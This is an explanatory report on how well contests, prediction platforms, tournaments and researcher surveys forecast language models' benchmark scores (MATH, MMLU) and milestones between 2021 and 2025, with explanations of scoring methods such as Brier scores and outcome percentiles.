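# How accurate were expectations for language model capabilities and deployment in 2022 and 2023?

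## What was being forecast, and how is a forecast's accuracy measured?

Between mid-2021 and late 2023, language models went from a tool for programmers to a mass-market product. During that time, forecasters, AI researchers, companies and commentators recorded their predictions of what the models would do and how widely people would use them. The dates for most of these have now passed. Checking the predictions takes care because people forecast different things, in different forms, and with different incentives to be accurate.

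A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network, called parameters, to improve these predictions across a very large body of writing. Models trained this way can perform a wide range of tasks. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of comparable design. With a few worked examples in its input and no further training, GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and do three-digit arithmetic.

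### Capability, deployment and adoption

Capability is what a model can do when tested, whether or not anyone uses it. Deployment means that the developer makes the model available through a product, a programming interface or published weights (the model's trained parameters). Adoption is the use of the model by people or firms.

ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, shows how far apart these can be. The GPT-3 paper appeared in May 2020, and within weeks OpenAI offered access through a programming interface. By March 2021, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021), more than 300 applications ran on the model and tens of thousands of developers were building on the platform. In November 2021 OpenAI (2021) dropped the waitlist, and a year later it released ChatGPT. OpenAI (2022) described the chatbot as a fine-tuned version (one trained further, on narrower data) of a GPT-3.5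 model that had finished training in early 2022. Thompson (2022), in *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT*, a commentator's overview rather than an audited count, reported that GPT-3 reached one million users within two years and ChatGPT did so within five days.

ChatGPT differed from its predecessors in training as well as presentation. OpenAI had trained it on written dialogues and on people's rankings of its answers. The launch page compared its response with that of InstructGPT, an earlier, related model, to a prompt about Columbus arriving in the United States in 2015. InstructGPT described how excited he was, while ChatGPT pointed out that he died in 1506. Even so, someone who judged the models' capability correctly in early 2022 could have been badly wrong about adoption by December.

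The releases that settled most of the forecasts fall within three years or so:

| Date | Model and developer | Access at release |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | Research paper; programming interface soon after |
| March 2022 | Chinchilla (DeepMind) | Research paper only |
| April 2022 | PaLM (Google) | Research paper only |
| 29 June 2022 | Minerva (Google), a version of PaLM with extra training on mathematics | Research paper only |
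| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Free public website |
| February 2023 | Llama (Meta) | Weights, for researchers who applied |
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Paying ChatGPT subscribers; waitlist for developers |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 (Meta) | Weights, with most commercial use allowed |

### Two benchmarks

Forecasts of capability need a measurable outcome. This was usually a model's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of problems that researchers use to compare models. Two benchmarks recur throughout the record.

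*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a set of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Guessing among the four options yields 25%. Crowd workers with no special training scored 34.5%, and GPT-3 scored 43.9%. The paper estimates expert performance at about 89.8%, combining strong candidates' scores on real exams with educated guesses where no such scores existed.

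Answers are harder to guess on MATH because it requires a free-form final answer, which a program compares with the correct one. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced the set of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, 5,000 of them for testing. The best model tested got 6.9%. For comparison, six university students had an hour to solve 20 problems without a calculator. One who disliked mathematics got 40%, and a three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. These human scores are a rough yardstick. A reader commenting under Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us*, a 2023 review of the forecasting record, thought that many of the problems were routine and that the time limit might explain the human scores.

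Neither benchmark separates the best models any longer. Several leading models have scored above 90% on MMLU, and some of the newest have no published score on it, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026). In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 language benchmarks, meaning that scores no longer reliably distinguish the top models. Saturation makes old forecasts harder to grade. Scores stop at 100%, so a forecast of 95% can be at most five points too low, however far models' abilities exceed what the test can measure.

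### Who made the forecasts

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) divides forecasting techniques into statistical ones, which most often extend a trend, and judgmental ones, which draw on people's opinions. The expectations of 2022 and 2023 were mostly judgmental, and the people who held them had very different stakes in being right.

Contest entrants either risked money or competed for a prize. In August 2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt opened a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Entrants predicted the best score on each of four benchmarks, including MATH and MMLU, as of 30 June in each of the next four years, with $5,000 in prizes per question (Steinhardt, 2022, *AI forecasting one year in*). The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) followed from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either superforecasters,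 who are generalists with a strong record in past contests, or domain experts, who needed no forecasting record.

Other forecasts came from standing platforms. Metaculus combines its users' probabilities into one forecast. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the probability. Researchers answered surveys about when machines would be able to do particular tasks, chiefly those that Katja Grace of AI Impacts ran in 2016 and 2022. Companies projected their own sales, often while seeking investment, and firms told statistical agencies whether they expected to use AI in the coming months. Public commentators seldom attached a probability or a date to their claims, which makes those claims the hardest to grade.

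Forecasters also had different access to information. One person who entered both the Hypermind contest and the XPT wrote, in a comment on Steinhardt's later review, that they had skipped the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's score months before the public did.

### Grading a forecast

The simplest forecast is a single number, called a point forecast, and its error is the difference between it and the result. Hypermind's entrants predicted 57.1% on MMLU for June 2022; the result was about 68%, so they were 11 points too low. This error doesn't measure how sure they were. A forecaster who thought anything from 45% to 75% was quite possible made a smaller mistake than one who thought scores above 60% were very unlikely.

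Forecasting contests ask for a full probability distribution. The outcome percentile is the share of the forecaster's probability that lay below the true value. A percentile of 50 means that the result matched the forecaster's median, and one above 95 means that the forecaster severely underestimated it. Steinhardt (2023) graded his own predictions for June 2023 this way in *AI forecasting two years in*. The MATH result fell at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result at his 66th. The forecaster's tools can distort this measure. For example, Hypermind's interface capped how wide some distributions could be.

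Percentiles from many questions are much more informative than a single one. If a forecaster is unbiased and has the right amount of confidence, the percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 100, with about a tenth of results below the 10th percentile and a tenth above the 90th. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, ran this check on 69 resolved questions and found that the pooled percentiles were consistent with an even spread. But when Prieto sorted the questions by kind, the results showed that forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. Pooling had hidden these errors because they cancelled out.

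For yes-or-no questions, the corresponding idea is calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of the events to which a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance, about 70% happen. Calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. Someone who answers 50% every time is perfectly calibrated if half the events happen, but their forecasts don't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

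The Brier score also takes account of how informative the probabilities are. As University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* sets out, each outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and the score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a model will reach a certain test score by the end of the year, a 60% chance that a company will publish its weights, and a 10% chance that a government will ban it. The model reaches the score, but neither of the other events happens. The squared errors are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 and (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01, which average about 0.137. A perfect forecaster would average 0, the worst possible would average 1, and one who always answered 50% would average 0.25. Dividing 0.137 by 0.25 and subtracting the result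 from 1 gives a skill score of about 0.45, meaning the average squared error is about 45% lower than from always answering 50%.

Squaring the error encourages forecasters to report what they believe. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but reports q, the expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest, and therefore best, when q equals p. Statisticians call any rule with this property a proper scoring rule, and Hypermind's professional forecasters typically earn money under such a rule. Published Brier scores are not always directly comparable, because Glenn Brier's original 1950 formula runs from 0 to 2 and gives exactly double the figure for yes-or-no questions. Some analysts, including Prieto, prefer logarithmic scores, which penalize confident misses far more heavily. If a forecaster gives 2% to an event that then happens, the Brier penalty is about 0.96, roughly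 four times the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. If the penalty is instead the negative natural logarithm of the probability, the figures are 3.9 and 0.69, and the penalty grows without limit as the stated probability approaches zero.

### Comparison with simple baselines

No score means much on its own, because some questions are easy. Forecasts are therefore compared with baselines, which are mechanical forecasts that require no insight. One baseline assumes no change from today's value, and another assumes that the current trend continues. The Hypermind forecast for MMLU missed by about 11 points, which looks poor on its own, but a no-change forecast would have missed by about 19. That forecast would have used the 48.9% that Hendrycks and colleagues had already reported in the MMLU paper for UnifiedQA, a model fine-tuned to answer questions.

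Over a wider range of subjects, forecasters often fail to beat these baselines. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the XPT's 172 questions that had resolved, on topics from AI to hydrogen prices. Individual participants, both superforecasters and experts, did not beat either baseline. The median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate, but there was only weak evidence that it beat "no change" and none that it beat the trend. The institute points out that many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly, which favors the baselines. Benchmark scores did not move slowly in 2022, and MATH was only months old when the Hypermind contest opened, so there was little history from which to calculate a trend.

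### How a grade can mislead

When a question's resolution criteria, the rules that decide what counts as the outcome, are vague, the choice of interpretation can change a forecast's grade by more than any difference in skill. Steinhardt accepted 69.6% as the best MATH score for June 2023. Weeks later, researchers reported 84.3% for GPT-4 with a tool that let it run code, and readers of his review disagreed over whether such results should count in future rounds. The text of the Metaculus question did not exclude them, but an early 2022 clarification in a comment under another question did, because a short program can solve many competition problems by trying a thousand options. Careful forecasters still have this problem. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports a prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year, which its author first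 judged to be refuted and later found more ambiguous.

The number of questions can also overstate the evidence, since one event may settle several of them. GPT-4 set the MMLU record for June 2023, and a fine-tuned GPT-4 set the MATH record. If OpenAI had held the model back for six months, both results would probably have been lower, and Steinhardt's two percentiles would have moved together. A set of n questions whose errors have a pairwise correlation of r provides roughly as much information about a forecaster's average bias as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent questions, so ten questions with a correlation of 0.5 count for less than two independent ones.

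The timing of one event can affect a forecast's measured accuracy just as much. Google's Minerva raised the MATH record from about 7% to 50.3% in June 2022, within a day of the contest's deadline. If Google had published in July, the entrants' forecast of 12.7% would have been judged too high based on published results, instead of far too low.

Hindsight can also make a conditional calculation look like a failed forecast. In the 2021 MATH paper, Hendrycks and colleagues calculated that reaching 40% accuracy would take about 10³⁵ parameters if accuracy kept rising with model size at the same rate. They concluded that progress would need new methods as well as larger models. Fifteen months later, Minerva passed 50% with 540 billion parameters, fewer by a factor of more than 10²³. Besides its size, Minerva relied on extra training on mathematical text, written-out reasoning, and a majority vote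 over many attempts. Written-out reasoning had not looked promising in 2021, when Hendrycks and colleagues found that their models did worse if they produced the steps before the answer.

A fair grade for a forecast depends on what a careful person could have known at the time. One commenter on Steinhardt's first review argued that the forecasters of 2021 had reason to give much wider distributions, because hardly anyone had yet tried to do well on MATH, and the best score on an earlier language benchmark, LAMBADA, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its introduction. But the commenter conceded that this argument also came after the result.

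## How well did forecasters predict language models' test scores?

Forecasters who made numerical predictions in 2021 expected much slower progress than there was. Those who tried again in mid-2022 did better, but their accuracy varied a lot by platform and benchmark.

### The 2021 forecasts for June 2022

Besides MATH and MMLU, Steinhardt chose two tests of computer vision for the Hypermind contest. In Something Something v2, a program has to name the action in short videos of people handling everyday objects. The other used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with an adversary altering each picture slightly to mislead the program. A program's robust accuracy is the share of these altered pictures it classifies correctly.

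| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

Both language results were far above the entrants' 90% intervals, while the vision results fell within them. Robustness was the only benchmark on which progress fell short of the forecast. Steinhardt found this worrying because it suggested that capabilities were improving quickly while safety properties lagged. A four-point shortfall on one benchmark is weak evidence for such a general conclusion, but it does show that the entrants didn't underestimate progress on every benchmark.

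Forecasters with better pay and software than the Hypermind entrants also underestimated progress on MATH. Steinhardt paid the forecasting group Samotsvety around $2,500 to predict the MATH record for 2026, using software that allowed any distribution. The 50.3% scored in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast. Low payouts may have made the Hypermind entrants careless. Between 60 and 70 people took part, so the average payout was about $20 per question. Hypermind's interface also limited how wide some distributions could be. But Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who entered the contest, thought he would very probably have placed his 95th percentile for MATH in June 2022 below the actual result even with a free choice of distribution. He was less sure about MMLU, giving a 40% chance that a better interface would have brought the result inside his interval.

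Steinhardt had expected lower scores than the entrants did. They forecast that accuracy on MATH would reach 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, and he said in 2021 that the 52% forecast had made him raise his own expectations considerably. When his group first released the dataset, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond any model. He concluded that the typical machine-learning researcher would have forecast less accurately than the entrants. That is plausible, but his evidence was mostly informal conversation, because nobody had collected researchers' predictions in advance.

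### Why the MATH record jumped

Google published Minerva's score just in time to count for June 2022, and the score was already within two points of the entrants' forecast for 2025. Google made Minerva by training PaLM further on 26 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of mathematical text. It then prompted the model with worked solutions so that the model would write out its own steps, had it attempt each problem many times, and took the most common answer as final.

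Voting helps because correct solutions all reach the same answer, while mistakes tend to produce different ones. Suppose a model gets a problem right in 30% of its attempts, and no single wrong answer appears in more than 10%. One attempt will usually fail, but the most common answer among a few hundred attempts will almost always be right.

The 540-billion-parameter version scored only about seven points higher than the 62-billion-parameter version, so a model roughly a ninth as large would still have passed 40%. Steinhardt also estimated that the smaller version, given 256 attempts per problem, found at least one properly reasoned solution to at least 68% of the problems, so much of the ability was present before anyone had a reliable way to pick out the model's good answers.

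The record on MATH barely moved in the 15 months before Minerva, then rose by 43 points in a day, although the underlying improvements had accumulated over a longer period. A benchmark record shows only the best published result. When few teams have seriously tried a new test, its record can stay flat while general models improve, then jump when one team combines a large model with methods suited to the task. Extrapolating from the earlier record would not predict such a jump.

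The MMLU result makes it harder to attribute the forecasters' errors to timing. DeepMind's Chinchilla, a general-purpose model, set the record of 67.5% in March 2022, three months before the deadline. The entrants' median forecast was ten points too low.

Neither Chinchilla nor Minerva was available to the public when it set its record. The contest's rules, which Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025* reproduces, accepted a score from a published paper or a laboratory's official announcement, even if the developer had not released the model. The forecasts were therefore about capability alone, and a business could have learned little from a correct one about which models it could buy. For MMLU, the rules excluded models trained specifically on that dataset.

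### The forecasts for June 2023

After the first results, Steinhardt challenged researchers to write down predictions. In July 2022, he and his research group spent an hour making forecasts for June 2023.

For MATH, they listed possible improvements to Minerva and judged that a gain of 14 points was easy to imagine and one of 21 fairly plausible, which would give 64% to 71%. They also extended the trend in MATH scores, which had risen by about 2.9 points a month since the benchmark appeared. Another year at that rate would bring the record to 85.1%. But other benchmarks had typically shown a large early gain followed by a slowdown, so Steinhardt assumed 60% of the earlier pace, which gave 71%.

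Steinhardt then estimated the chance of no significant progress. Papers introducing a new leading language model had appeared about 1.7 times a year. If such papers arrive independently at a constant average rate, the probability of none in a year is e^(−1.7), or about 18%. For papers that advanced mathematical reasoning, he assumed 1.1 a year, which gives 33%. Multiplying the two gives 6%. He raised this to about 12% because a year with few papers of one kind would probably have few of the other, and because the developers of a new model might not test it on MATH or use all of Minerva's methods.

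The MMLU forecast relied on a gap between two existing models' scores. Minerva scored 75% on the benchmark's science and mathematics subjects, where Chinchilla scored 54.9%. These make up 19 of the 57 subjects, so a model with the strengths of both would raise Chinchilla's overall score by (75 − 54.9) × 19/57, or about 6.7 points, to 74.2%. Hypermind's median forecast for June 2023 was 72.5% at the time, below this combined estimate. Steinhardt said publicly that the median looked too low.

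The forecasts of July 2022 can be set beside two mechanical baselines, a no-change forecast and a straight continuation of the monthly trends that Steinhardt had calculated:

| Forecast for June 2023 | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 50.3% | 67.5% |
| Trend continues | 85.1% | 81.9% |
| Hypermind median | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Metaculus median | 74% | about 83% |
| Result | 69.6% | 86.4% |

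On MATH, the Hypermind and Metaculus forecasts were about equally accurate, and each beat both baselines. Hypermind's forecast was about five points too low and Metaculus's about four points too high. On MMLU, Metaculus missed by roughly three points and Hypermind by 14, a larger error than extending a straight line through past results would have produced.

Steinhardt's own forecasts were close to those of Metaculus, and both results fell near the middle of his distributions. In *AI forecasting two years in*, he ranked Metaculus and himself roughly level at the top, followed by the XPT's AI experts, the XPT's superforecasters, and Hypermind. Hypermind came last even though its forecasters had an extra month, until 14 August, and could have read his published reasoning. One person who had entered both contests thought Hypermind's traders were less informed, and suspected that displaying current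 scores lowered the guesses of uninformed forecasters. This person also asked whether some forecasts were left over from the year before.

The middle of this ranking is less certain than its ends. The XPT asked about 2024 and 2030, not 2023, so Steinhardt used Metaculus' August 2023 forecast for 2024 in place of the true result. If a group's 95th percentile is well calibrated, a better-informed forecaster should on average see about a 5% chance of a result above it. Metaculus gave a 25% chance that the MATH record would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 50% chance for MMLU. For the experts, the chances were 15% on MATH and 30% on MMLU. Steinhardt's own 95th percentile on MATH was better calibrated, with a 7% chance of a result above it, though his median of 80.7% was almost the same as the experts' 80%. He credited his practice in calibration, since novices tend to make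 their intervals too narrow.

So Metaculus was ranked as a competitor and also used to judge two others. The forecaster who compiled the ranking shared first place in it, and he acknowledged that it covered few questions. Metaculus' MATH forecast also got worse with time. Its *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) had a final median of 76.3% for June 2023, and the result was just below the lower quartile of 70.7%. The final MMLU median, in Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset*, was almost exactly right at 86.6%, but OpenAI had published GPT-4's score in March, so this forecast probably required little more than knowing that score.

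### Were Steinhardt's reasons right?

A forecaster can reach a good number by a bad route. Because Steinhardt had published his reasoning, he could compare the improvements he had expected on MATH with those that produced the new record. That record came from *Let's Verify Step by Step*, an OpenAI paper that used a fine-tuned GPT-4. He accounted for 18 points of the 19-point rise:

| Source of improvement | Expected in July 2022 | Estimated contribution by June 2023 |
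|---|---|---|
| Better balance of model size and data | 4 points, but unlikely to happen | 4 |
| Larger model | About 2 points, if it happened | 5 |
| More general training data | Not considered | 2 |
| More mathematical fine-tuning | About 5 points | −1 |
| Better written-out reasoning | 3 to 5 points, perhaps 10 | 8 |
| Something better than a majority vote | 8 points, perhaps 25 | 0 |

The right-hand column is itself guesswork, because OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size or training data. Steinhardt had named most of the right factors, but several of his estimates were wrong in opposite directions, so the errors largely cancelled out. He had forgotten that a larger model is usually trained on more data too. He also had not considered that a factor could shrink, but OpenAI used only 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text where Google had used 26 billion. He had expected written-out reasoning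 to improve through better prompts, but he later thought most of the gain came from training GPT-4 on its own successful step-by-step solutions.

The zero in the last row depends on the contest's rule about training data. OpenAI's paper included a method that beat majority voting by about ten points, but its training used data that the contest did not allow. If the contest had allowed that data, the record would have been close to 80%, and Steinhardt's forecast would have been somewhat too low instead of slightly too high.

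His reasoning on MMLU needed less correction. He had expected the gains to come from better general-purpose models, and GPT-4 set the record with a plain five-example prompt, without writing out its reasoning or looking anything up.

These results changed Steinhardt's opinion of experts. A year earlier he had thought researchers underestimated progress even more than generalist forecasters did, but the XPT's experts did better than its superforecasters. He suspected that experts willing to register predictions were better forecasters than experts in general. He also thought effort mattered, since the opinions he had heard in 2022 were casual remarks, while the XPT's experts had written down probability distributions with some money at stake.

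### Should a model be allowed a calculator?

People disputed GPT-4's score of 84.3% on MATH with a code-running tool because they disagreed about what the benchmark was supposed to measure. Defenders of a ban on calculators pointed out that the competitions the problems came from forbid them, and that the human scores came from people working without them. One defender did not object to calculators on MMLU, where many of the underlying exams permit them.

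Opponents of a calculator ban thought it artificial. One wrote that the calculator runs on the same hardware as the model, and that a neural network could in principle contain its own calculator. The other side replied that exams that ban calculators still allow mental arithmetic, and that the line between a model with tools and one without is clear enough.

The no-calculator rule suits a question about reasoning, but a question about what a user could get done would count the tool. Forecasters had not all been answering the same question. *A model/ensemble of models will achieve >90% on the MATH dataset*, a prediction made before Minerva, included the no-calculator rule in its title. Steinhardt's group had listed calculators among the possible improvements in July 2022 and put the chance that someone would try one at about 50%, provided that a major laboratory published work on mathematics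 that year. The 84.3% score came too late to affect the 2023 round. If it had come in time and counted, it would have been just above the Metaculus community's upper quartile, which was 83% in July 2022.

### The forecasts for 2024 and 2025

The original MATH forecasts for 2023 to 2025 were too low. Minerva passed the forecasts for 2023 (21%) and 2024 (31%) in June 2022, and GPT-4 passed the 2025 forecast of 52% two years early.

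The Metaculus question on the same dates closed to predictions on 29 June 2025 but was still unresolved that October, so it had not yet provided official results for the later dates. Barnett (2021) asked for the record by 1 January 2025 in a related question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, which resolved at 94.8%. A record cannot fall, so the 2021 forecast of 52% for June 2025 was at least 42 points too low. The no-calculator clarification had appeared under Barnett's question, so the 94.8% presumably does not depend on such tools.

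Forecasts made a year later, after Minerva, were far more accurate. In July 2022 the Metaculus community's median forecasts for MATH were 83% in 2024 and 88% in 2025. The 2025 forecast was at least seven points too low, about a sixth of the error in the original forecast. For MMLU the community expected 88% and then 93%, and the leading models later passed 90%. Forecasters had learned more about MATH from Minerva's surprising result than from all the earlier results on the benchmark. They also had less room for error, because Minerva's score was only 50 points below the maximum.

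### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT gives a broader test because it asked superforecasters and domain experts the same questions. Participants first made forecasts alone, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). They then joined online groups made up of only superforecasters or only experts. The organizers later merged these groups, and the superforecasters and experts debated each other. Participants could revise their forecasts along the way. The tournament rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

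Most participants spent dozens of hours on this, and few changed their minds about the major risks. Some later commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* that the discussion had been slow and tiring. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies, by which time the details of the question had faded.

A published result could change the superforecasters' forecasts, although argument did not. In the first stage, when the typical forecast was made in July 2022, their 95th percentile for the 2024 record on the MATH benchmark was 55%, barely above the score Minerva had just achieved. They raised their forecasts substantially by the final stage. The experts' initial forecasts were higher, perhaps only because more of them had already heard about Minerva.

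In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, scored the 38 questions that had resolved. Four of the outcomes concerned AI performance. Besides MATH and MMLU, they included QuALITY, a test of multiple-choice questions about long passages, and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The two groups had given these outcomes the following average probabilities:

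| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

In the first three rows, the probability given to "the outcome" depends on how wide a range of scores counts as that outcome. Suppose a forecaster thinks every score from 60% to 100% is equally likely. The same forecast gives 25% to a range ten points wide and 12.5% to a range five points wide. An outcome percentile would show how far into the tail the result fell, but a figure of 9.3% does not. The average probability is also not a proper scoring rule, because a forecaster could raise her expected score by putting all her probability on the range she thought most likely. The gap between the groups is more informative than the level of either, since the width of a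 range affects both. The experts gave each of the four outcomes at least twice the probability that the superforecasters did.

The olympiad result does not have this problem, and it was the result that surprised both groups most. According to OpenAI's statement in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, its model worked under the contestants' conditions, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet access. OpenAI described it as a general reasoning model, not one built for the olympiad. Google DeepMind announced a gold-level result a few days later. All the models failed the sixth problem, usually the hardest. Planned Obsolescence reports that several AI systems got full marks at the July 2026 olympiad.

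### Did the experts know more?

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The XPT's most and least accurate participant groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A comparison sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the tournament's 3rd percentile.

The experts' advantage on AI must then have been offset by worse forecasts on other topics, apparently including climate technology. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the experts expected 0.60 million tonnes a year, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts expected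 faster technical change than the superforecasters in all of these areas, which made their forecasts more accurate on language models but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. Their lead on AI may reflect knowledge of the field, but a general optimism about technology would have produced much the same pattern. Four AI outcomes that all depend on the same few laboratories are not enough to show which explanation is right.

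The XPT's experts were also an unusual sample and should not be taken as representative of AI researchers in general. A commenter on the institute's announcement said that 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters, and argued that the experts who joined and stayed were probably more open to unconventional ideas than their colleagues. Another commenter quoted the tournament's finding that about 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about advanced AI.

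Combining forecasts improved accuracy more than choosing between the groups did. The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than the typical individual's forecast by roughly one standard deviation, more than five times the largest gap between groups. Taking a median partly cancels individual errors but not errors that everyone shares, which is why Hypermind's crowd could be so inaccurate on MATH in 2022.

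For benchmark scores, neither assuming no change nor extending the current trend is reliable over more than a year or so, although simple baselines were hard to beat over the XPT's 38 questions. Starting from Minerva's 50.3% in June 2022, a no-change forecast would have been 44 points too low by the start of 2025. Extending the early trend of 2.9 points a month would have predicted a score above 100% before the end of 2023. A sensible forecast had to assume fast progress that slowed near the top of the scale, as Steinhardt and the Metaculus community did.

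Later forecasters were more accurate on several harder tests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median predictions in a survey with the end-of-year scores. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, the median prediction was 40% and the actual score was 40.7%. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real software bugs, forecasters predicted 88%, but the actual score was 80.9%. Their prediction was far too low only on Cybench, a set of tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions, where they expected 62% and the best model scored 82%.

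## When did AI researchers expect particular tasks to be achieved?

The contests were about scores on existing tests, but in Katja Grace's surveys, AI researchers predicted when AI would be able to do whole tasks, such as folding laundry, writing a school essay or proving a new theorem. The 2016 predictions looked accurate six years later, while the 2022 predictions looked poor within months. In 2023, respondents expected one mathematical achievement around mid-century, but it came in 2026.

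### Who answered, and what they were asked

For the survey in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues invited everyone who had published in 2015 at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. For the 2022 survey, the organizers invited a random half of those who had published there in 2021, about 4,271 people according to AI Impacts. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues added four venues for the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and paid respondents $50. Respondents from the old and new venues had similar opinions.

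| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | May to June | June to August | October |
| Responses | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Tasks | 32 | 32 | 39 |

Each person answered questions about only a few randomly chosen tasks. In 2016, as few as 24 people estimated when a given task would be achieved, compared with around 250 in 2023.

The organizers told respondents to treat a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. The dates are therefore forecasts of capability, not of deployment or adoption. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for a task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half estimated the chance that it would be feasible within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years.

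Either way, each person supplied three points, each pairing a date with a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve from a standard family, the gamma distributions, to each person's points. The curve starts at 0% on the day of the survey and rises towards 100%. They then averaged the curves year by year:

combined probability by year t = (1/n) × Σ (person i's probability by year t)

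If one person's curve has reached 90% by 2030 and another's has reached 20%, the combined probability for 2030 is 55%. The headline date for a task is the year when the combined curve crosses 50%. This method poorly represents the view of a respondent who thinks a task may never be feasible, because every gamma curve eventually approaches 100%.

The aggregate forecast depends heavily on how individual answers are combined. *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (2022), by Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, reports a related survey from 2019 and also reanalyzes the 2016 answers. It takes the median across respondents of the numbers that define each person's curve, instead of averaging the curves. For beating professional testers at all Atari games, this method gave late 2033, while Grace and colleagues had got 2025 from the same answers.

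A simpler summary, the median number of years given by respondents who were asked for years, differs again. For 2016 the two summaries compare as follows:

| Task | Median answer (years) | Combined curve (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best humans at Angry Birds | 4 | 3 |
| Handle phone banking as well as a person | 6 | 8.2 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 7 | 9.6 |
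| Write Python code for a simple algorithm | 10 | 8.2 |
| Prove theorems publishable in top journals | 50 | 43.4 |

People who later praised the 2016 forecasts often cited the essay-writing task, because the median answer was seven years, which gives 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. But the combined forecast that Grace and colleagues published was 2026.

### How accurate were the 2016 dates?

Patrick Levermore, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, graded all 32 tasks in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. Levermore (2023) judged that AI had done 10 of them, with a plausible range of 7 to 15. The respondents' median answers implied that AI would have done about 9 by then.

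To calculate a Brier score, Levermore used the probability that respondents gave of each task being achieved within five and a half years, leaving a further year for a laboratory to build the system. He rounded each probability down to the nearest one in the survey questions, so a task with a 10% chance by year three and a 50% chance by year ten counted as 10%. The score was 0.21, better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.

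He then recalculated the score as if respondents had expected everything to take longer, or less time:

| Change to every date | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times as long | 0.26 or 0.27 (he gives both) |
| 1.2 times as long | 0.25 |
| None | 0.21 |
| 1.2 times as fast | 0.24 |
| 1.5 times as fast | 0.29 |

The actual dates scored best, which suggests that respondents had no strong overall bias towards early or late dates. But a score of 0.21 is little evidence that they could tell which tasks would come first. The median answers implied that about 29% of the tasks would be done, and giving every task a 29% chance would have scored about 0.215. Interpolating between the stated probabilities gives about 0.22, so Levermore's rounding does not explain the weak result.

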